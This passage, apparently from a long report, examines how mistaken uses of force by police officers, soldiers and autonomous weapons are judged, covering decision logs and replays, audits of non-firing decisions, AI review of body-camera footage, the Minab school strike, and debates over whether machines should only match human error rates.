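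The criminal test is less generous to officers than it looks, because the more unreasonable a belief is, the less likely a jury is to accept that the officer held it. The test suits a murder trial, which decides whether to imprison someone for a sincere mistake. A misconduct hearing decides whether the officer should keep carrying a gun, and an officer who mistakes phones for pistols is dangerous even if the mistakes are sincere. Police representatives reply that officers will stop volunteering for armed duty if they can lose their careers over an honest mistake.

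In October 2025 the British government sided with the police and said it would change the rules so that misconduct hearings use the criminal test. A misconduct panel cleared W80 the same year, about ten years after the shooting.

### The reasonable commander

In war, investigators ask what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position, with the information that was available or that he should have obtained. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied a version of this test to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected a Soviet advance, which never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the situation, as it appeared to him at the time, could justify his decision.

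A strike on the wrong person can therefore be lawful. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed an aid worker's car through Kabul for about eight hours, mistook it for a car bomb and destroyed it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found mistakes and confirmation bias but no violation of the law of war. The deaths alone do not refute his conclusion, but someone can dispute it by arguing that the crew could feasibly have checked more.

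A strike can also be unlawful without being a war crime. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of war but had not committed a war crime, because they had not known the building was a hospital. Some lawyers think recklessness should be enough for a war crime charge.

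If an autonomous weapon destroys a tractor by mistake, investigators would have to judge the people who approved the weapon, chose its settings and launched it. They would ask whether a reasonable commander, given the weapon's test results, would have trusted it in that place. A second mistake of this kind would be harder for those people to excuse, because every copy of the weapon that runs the same software probably has the same fault. Once the army knows about one mistake, it has reason to expect others.

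### What a log must hold

Investigators have long used recorded data to check human accounts. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 passengers. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's own recorded data showed that it was climbing. The Navy's investigators could prove that the crew had misread the data, but they had to rely on interviews and on what psychologists know about stress and expectation to explain why.

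An autonomous weapon could leave a fuller record. Investigators would need at least the following.

| What to store | What investigators could check |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, with times and positions | What the weapon could have detected |
| Intelligence and no-strike lists, with the date of each entry | Whether the information was out of date |
| Exact software version, model and settings | Whether the weapon ran what officials had approved |
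| The score of every candidate, and the threshold | How close the decision was and what else the weapon considered |
| Orders in force, and who approved them | Whether anyone exceeded their authority |
| What the operator saw, and for how long | Whether the operator had a real chance to intervene |
| Faults, position error and lost communications | Whether something had broken |

The army also has to protect the log from editing, for example by sending a digital fingerprint of it to an independent office. A munition with no radio link poses a harder problem because it destroys its sensor data along with itself. Investigators would know the orders and the software version from the launcher's records, but not what the camera recorded in the last ten seconds.

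### Replaying a decision

Suppose the weapon searching the valley for self-propelled guns destroys a tractor, and its log survives. Investigators run the stored software on the stored image and get the same score the weapon recorded, 0.93, which is above its threshold of 0.91. The weapon therefore applied its settings correctly, and the mistake was in the classifier. The investigators then change one thing at a time.

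| What the investigators run | Score | Does the weapon fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.93 | Yes |
| Image from two seconds earlier | 0.58 | No |
| Original image with a long pipe on the tractor edited out | 0.35 | No |
| Original image, previous software version | 0.64 | No |

This is far more than investigators could learn from an officer. They can't put W80 back beside the car, remove the bag from Baker's chest and see whether W80 still fires. With the autonomous weapon, they have learned that the pipe mattered, that the score was unstable and that the latest update probably made the weapon worse. They can also run the same software on a thousand other pictures of tractors to find out how common the fault is.

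They still don't know why the network gave the tractor such a high score. It may have learned to treat any long tube as a gun barrel, or it may respond to pipes only against dry grass. The edited picture is slightly unnatural, which could account for part of the drop in the score. If the original score had been 0.9101, even a replay might have been inconclusive, since rounding differences between two computer chips could move the score across the threshold.

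People reviewing a use of force cannot learn what would have happened if the weapon had waited. The log contains only what the camera recorded on the path the weapon took, so they have to simulate anything the weapon would have detected from another angle.

Replay also can't determine who is at fault. The engineers retrained the classifier, an official approved the update without repeating the tractor tests, an officer set the threshold, and a commander launched the weapon near farms. Each may have relied reasonably on what the others said. The log can help show what each of them did and when, but a board or court has to decide what they should have known.

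### Auditing decisions not to fire

Records of shootings don't include the number of harmless people and objects correctly left alone, but a weapon that logs every potential target it evaluates could provide that number.

Suppose a weapon assesses 50,000 vehicles over a campaign and fires at 40, of which 38 are enemy guns and two are tractors. A review of only its attacks would find that 95% were correct. Auditors then examine a random 1,000 of the 49,960 vehicles it did not attack, and find 990 harmless vehicles and ten guns. At that rate, the vehicles it did not attack include about 49,460 harmless ones and 500 guns. The weapon therefore attacked about 1 in 25,000 harmless vehicles, which is its false-alarm rate, and only about 7% of the guns. Because the sample contains just ten guns, the number missed could plausibly be from about 240 to 920.

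Auditors would also find near misses, such as a school bus that scored 0.90 against the threshold of 0.91, and engineers could correct the fault before anyone died.

The audit has drawbacks, however. Somebody has to establish what each sampled vehicle was, which may be impossible behind enemy lines. Auditors also have to decide what counts as one decision, because a truck that appears in 300 frames could count once or 300 times, and including every rock and tree would make the false-alarm rate look tiny. With police robots or body cameras, the audit would require storing footage of people who did nothing wrong. Commanders might also respond to a list of missed guns by lowering the threshold, which would endanger more civilians.

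These are reasons to limit the audit rather than abandon it. Auditors could keep a small random sample plus the cases closest to the threshold, delete the rest, and report misses and false alarms together. They should also count each vehicle or person once and publish that rule, because otherwise two armies could report very different rates for the same weapon.

### AI review of body-camera footage

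Police already store a lot of footage from encounters that ended without force, but few people have time to watch it. In a year-long London trial, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video. Mustafa and Husain (2026) cite this figure in *From Weapons to Events* to explain why reviewers usually watch footage only after a complaint or serious incident. In November they published a test of whether AI could do some of this review.

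Four systems processed 27 publicly released recordings from 16 British police forces, 118 minutes in all. Each system listed events, such as a search, a handcuffing or the use of a Taser, and produced a transcript that labelled each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else. The table gives the share of reported events that the footage did not support, and the share of utterances that the system did not label with the right kind of speaker.

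| System | Unsupported events | Misattributed utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own pipeline | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% |

At the best system's rate, a summary listing 50 events would contain about seven that the recording did not support. Confusing speakers could be just as serious, because a board might attribute an officer's threat to the suspect. The second column also includes speech that a system missed, so not every error in it attributed words to the wrong person.

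The systems did worst on recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, which are common when police use force. Only three of the 27 recordings were of this kind, so how much worse the systems do on them is uncertain. News outlets had published 24 of the recordings, many of them from severe or high-profile incidents, so the systems might do better on an ordinary traffic stop.

Another AI model judged which events the footage supported. Mustafa and Husain compared its verdicts with human ones on 100 events, and 96 matched. The model accepted one of the 25 events that people had marked as unsupported, but with so few examples, its true rate of accepting such events could be as high as one in five. The 13.6% figure could therefore be somewhat too low.

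Each system processed a minute of footage in less than 39 seconds, so it could help a supervisor find the moments worth watching. Mustafa and Husain say nobody should use the output to assess a use of force without independent human and legal review. They add that a person can contest an AI-generated claim only if they know that software produced it, which version was used, which part of the footage the claim relies on, and how often the system is wrong in similar conditions.

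### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

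Within two weeks of the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a formal investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a military target in its target coding, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

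The label was probably about a decade out of date. The school had once shared a compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, satellite images from 2013 showed a single site, but images from 2016 showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance to the school. Analysts had not updated all the information before the war began.

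AI's role is less clear. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and O'Connor notes press reports that blamed over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. Officials had told The New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Human error and technology could both have contributed, because people have less time to notice the date of an old database entry when software turns it into a target more quickly.

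Maven's logs alone might not settle the question. *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (LampLighter, 2026), a post on a news aggregator, quotes a report that investigators had found an analyst's overlooked remark and intelligence systems that were not connected to one another. If the remark never reached Maven, the logs would not contain it.

Whether the strike was lawful depends on what the planners could feasibly have checked. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. The age of the fence makes this a strong argument, but judging individual commanders would require knowing who had seen the newer images and what they told the planners.

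The Pentagon has not released the evidence that would answer this. In April, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination, yet by July leaders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the defense secretary's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the 3 November elections. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the findings were still unpublished.

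Secrecy during a war can be legitimate, since a full report might reveal how the military gathers intelligence. But the Pentagon published a redacted version of its Kunduz investigation less than seven months after that attack, while American forces were still fighting in Afghanistan. Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm analyst, told O'Connor that the biggest risk with military AI is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Investigators have apparently checked in the Minab case, but without seeing their findings, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has corrected other database entries of the same age.

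## Whether matching human officers is the right standard

Courts judge an officer by asking what a reasonable officer would have done. Some scholars would judge machines in a similar way and allow an autonomous weapon once it makes no more mistakes than the people it replaces. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, defends this standard for war.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does exactly what he intends. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and he doubts that training can remove these faults in combat. Because sensors and software keep improving, he expects machines eventually to obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

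Under the test Heller (2025) sets out in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if the state proves that the weapon would comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but that they may become suitable for close fighting in dense cities only after decades, "and perhaps never."

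He is optimistic partly because he treats much of distinction as object recognition. The law requires soldiers to look for uniforms, raised hands and white flags, rather than infer intentions. This approach works fairly well against uniformed armies but helps little with police work, which depends on judging conduct.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that Heller examines people's faults closely but accepts companies' claims about machines. One of his accuracy figures, 94.78%, is for software that sorts photographs of consumer products. Another, nearly 95%, comes from a promotional video for a weapon scanner meant for places like shopping malls. The performance of such scanners in schools and subways supports the objection. Heller now advises taking corporate claims with "a large grain of salt", but replies that armies can't test soldiers in every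 situation either.

Human performance is also poorly measured. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks how anyone can compare humans with autonomous weapons without statistics on human targeting errors. Simulator studies provide some, but the rates of wrongful shooting they report range from zero to over 60%. A requirement to match human officers therefore means little unless it specifies which officers and which test.

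### Trabucco's research plan

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) found no systematic comparison of soldiers and machines. They proposed making one by breaking each legal rule into mental tasks, measuring how well soldiers and machines perform them, and estimating how much each could improve. The results would show the situations in which each does better.

One of Trabucco and Heller's examples is the 2011 attack on the girls cutting grass in Kunar. To spare them, an attacker had to recognize civilian clothes, see that nobody wore a fighter's emblem, tell cutting grass from digging a position, and tell a sickle from a rifle. Trabucco and Heller think a machine might eventually do better, because it wouldn't be afraid or expect to find an enemy. They also cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to mistake objects other people were holding for guns.

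But software can also be biased toward identifying people as armed, for instance if its training images contained a much larger share of armed people than the hillside does. Telling farm work from military digging also requires judging conduct, and the paper concedes that machines lag behind people in judgement.

Some of the evidence that soldiers identify targets poorly is weaker than it looks. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles destroyed. This share is high partly because the enemy destroyed so few, and it doesn't measure how often gunners misidentified a vehicle.

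For situations that machines can't handle, Trabucco and Heller suggest letting the machines attack only categories that are "without question, targetable". They say this would essentially guarantee compliance with distinction. The restriction would remove many hard legal questions, but a weapon limited to tanks could still misidentify a tractor as a tank.

### Wood's bomb and drone

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that critics have misread the rule of distinction, and that it governs attacks rather than weapons. On his reading, it forbids commanders to direct attacks at civilians, but a weapon can be lawful without being able to recognize civilians, as bombs are.

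In Wood's example, an enemy headquarters in a city contains soldiers and five to ten civilian staff. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes classifies mops as rifles and telephone receivers as pistols. Wood supposes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. Both attacks would then be proportionate, and the duty to minimize harm would require the commander to choose the drone.

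One could object that the bomb kills a secretary because she is near the target, while the drone selects her as a target. Wood replies that in both cases the commander directs the weapon at the headquarters, and that the drone can't "attack" anyone in the legal sense because it is not an agent. The secretary is more likely to survive the drone than the bomb.

The example, however, compares a machine with a bomb rather than with a person. If the commander could feasibly send soldiers who would kill only one civilian, the drone would no longer be the most careful choice. Police can't rely on the argument because their rules require grounds for shooting each person.

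Wood also argues that the duty to recognize wounded soldiers depends on what the attacker can see. Infantry clearing a trench can often tell that a man is too badly wounded to fight, but a pilot firing from a fast jet can't. By the same reasoning, a ground robot with a good camera should have to meet the infantry's standard.

### Ramos on close combat

Ramos, who led the Ranger platoon that fired on the wrong location, accepts that machines may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but rejects them for close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and social cues to work out which. He writes that "AI computes; it does not judge", and he doesn't expect more data or computing power to change that.

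Ramos and Heller largely agree about where machines will do best and worst, but they disagree about whether a test could settle the matter. If a machine repeatedly distinguished playing children from bombers better than Rangers did, Heller would want armies to use it. Ramos could still say that the machine was only computing, but that would no longer be a reason to think children were safer with soldiers.

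### The objection that no error rate can answer

Other critics would reject the machine even then. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit with years of humanitarian work in Nigeria, argues that a decision to kill "requires a conscience". Someone may authorize an autonomous weapon, but nobody considers and chooses each death when it happens. In his view, talk of thresholds and acceptable risk obscures this.

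Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, similarly describes responsibility as a relationship between people, in which those affected by force count as humans and not as data points. The former UN investigator Christof Heyns applied the objection to policing, where he called force delivered by unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity" (quoted in ICRC, *Autonomous weapon systems*, 2018). His wording would also cover the remotely operated robot in Dallas.

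Heller replies that such objections would condemn much of modern warfare. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees its victims, and the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can attack whatever submarine it finds. He adds that whoever sets a weapon's targeting rules has decided to kill. The philosopher Jack Madock argues that minimizing human suffering matters most in war, and that critics focus on properties that have little to do with that goal. Schwarz and Renic answer that even a soldier firing blindly into an area understands what killing means, whereas a machine can't.

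If machines did kill fewer civilians, Heller's side would have the stronger argument about bystanders, because it is hard to justify to a farmer why she must face a greater risk of death so that a person, rather than a machine, makes any mistake.

The case for conscience is stronger when force would be lawful but unnecessary. An officer who may lawfully shoot a man with a knife might instead talk him into dropping it. Heller thinks sparing lawful targets can make a war worse, but in police work it usually saves a life. A test that counted every lawful shooting as a success would miss the deaths that restraint could have prevented, so researchers should count all deaths as well as wrongful ones.

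### The same error rate can do different harm

Suppose 100 officers each meet a man with an unusual umbrella, and each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a rifle and shooting him. On average there will be one wrongful shooting, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. Now suppose 100 robots replace the officers and all run the same model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has learned to make that mistake every time. The average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that the robots will shoot all 100 men.

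The harm the robots do depends partly on how quickly they meet these men. If they meet one a week, the department can switch off every robot after the first shooting, and the fleet may do less harm than the officers would. Nobody will have time to react if the robots meet all 100 on the same night. Officers can also share mistakes, for instance after the same bad training or radio report, but rarely as completely as the robots do.

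Armies already use shared target profiles. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the Russian drones sent to Zaporizhzhia had all learned to attack fuel canisters, and that treating every canister as a target is probably a war crime. Software with that profile could repeat the legal error at any petrol station, even if it recognized canisters perfectly.

A better average can also hide worse results for some people. Suppose officers in a simulator wrongly shoot at 1% of harmless people, whatever group they belong to. A machine wrongly shoots at 0.3% of a group of 9,000 and 4% of a group of 1,000. It makes 67 mistakes where officers would make 100, but people in the smaller group face four times the risk they face from officers. That group could be an ethnic minority or people who walk with crutches. Buyers could require a machine to do at least as well as officers for each group,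 though testers can check only the groups they think to record.

Total harm also depends on how often police or armies use the machine. If a robot shoots harmless people at half the rate officers do, but the department sends it into five times as many confrontations, it will shoot two and a half times as many harmless people. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is a related one, that lower casualties make it easier for democracies to go to war.

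Matching human officers is too low a standard for a robot working alone, because the robot can accept the risk of waiting before it shoots. If it still shoots as many harmless people as officers do, it is killing people it could have spared.

### When a person and a machine decide together

Bo thinks comparing humans with machines is the wrong approach, because most armies plan to combine them. She quotes a source who told +972, an Israeli news outlet, that people often spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, mainly to check that the target was male. That check could catch only cases where Lavender had proposed a woman by mistake.

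An operator and a machine working as a team can do worse than either would alone. Suppose each alone would get 10 of 100 cases wrong. If the operator accepts eight of the machine's ten mistakes and overrules six of its 90 correct answers, the team gets 14 wrong.

Heller recognizes both problems and concludes that people should be in the loop if the weapon can't be trusted and out of it if it can. But even when a weapon is generally reliable, an operator could catch the few mistakes that are obvious to a person. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Requiring an officer to approve a robot's decisions therefore doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, so researchers have to test the officer and robot together.

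### A fair experiment

A fair experiment would compare officers on the scene, officers operating a robot remotely, a machine acting alone, and officers approving a machine's proposals. The robots would not need real weapons.

| Part of the test | What researchers should do | Problem avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Give every group the same new scenes, with actors who respond to commands | The machine may have trained on the test, or a fixed script may rule out talking |
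| Base rate | Make attackers rare, as they are on duty | People who expect attacks shoot sooner |
| Information | Run one round with identical camera feeds and dispatch reports, and another with normal equipment | A better camera may look like better judgement |
| Holding fire | Let everyone wait, move back or ask for help, and record who gets hurt | Forced choices hide a robot's main advantage |
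| Results | Report false alarms and misses separately, by group and by scene | A machine that never fires would have no false alarms |

The second round matters because reliability depends on who uses a system and where. For this reason, *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that laboratory scores for machines and people can't be compared directly. Researchers should therefore limit their conclusions to the kinds of officers, equipment and places they tested.

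The experiment would be large but possible. If officers wrongly shot 2% of harmless people and the machine 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 encounters with harmless people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 23 for each of 100 officers, before allowing for similarities between scenes. If mistakes were rarer, the experiment would need far more encounters.

No published study appears to have met these conditions by late 2026, though armies may have unpublished results. The closest military figures, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, cover only how often soldiers and Maven each recognized tanks.

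Police research is no closer. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026) tested language models on 75 questions drawn from Korean police manuals, with police experts helping to grade the answers. The test measures knowledge of procedure, not decisions during an encounter. British forces already use AI to match knives to a catalogue, but Mustafa and Husain note that its accuracy in the field has not been measured.

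*What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) compares AI reviewers with a human reference, using clips mostly from films, web videos and news. It doesn't test decisions to use force, but its results show how much definitions matter. The software marked 715 lines of speech as threats when the definition included giving orders, and 129 when the researchers limited it to threats of violence. A comparison between an autonomous system and human officers would need one definition for both, fixed in advance.
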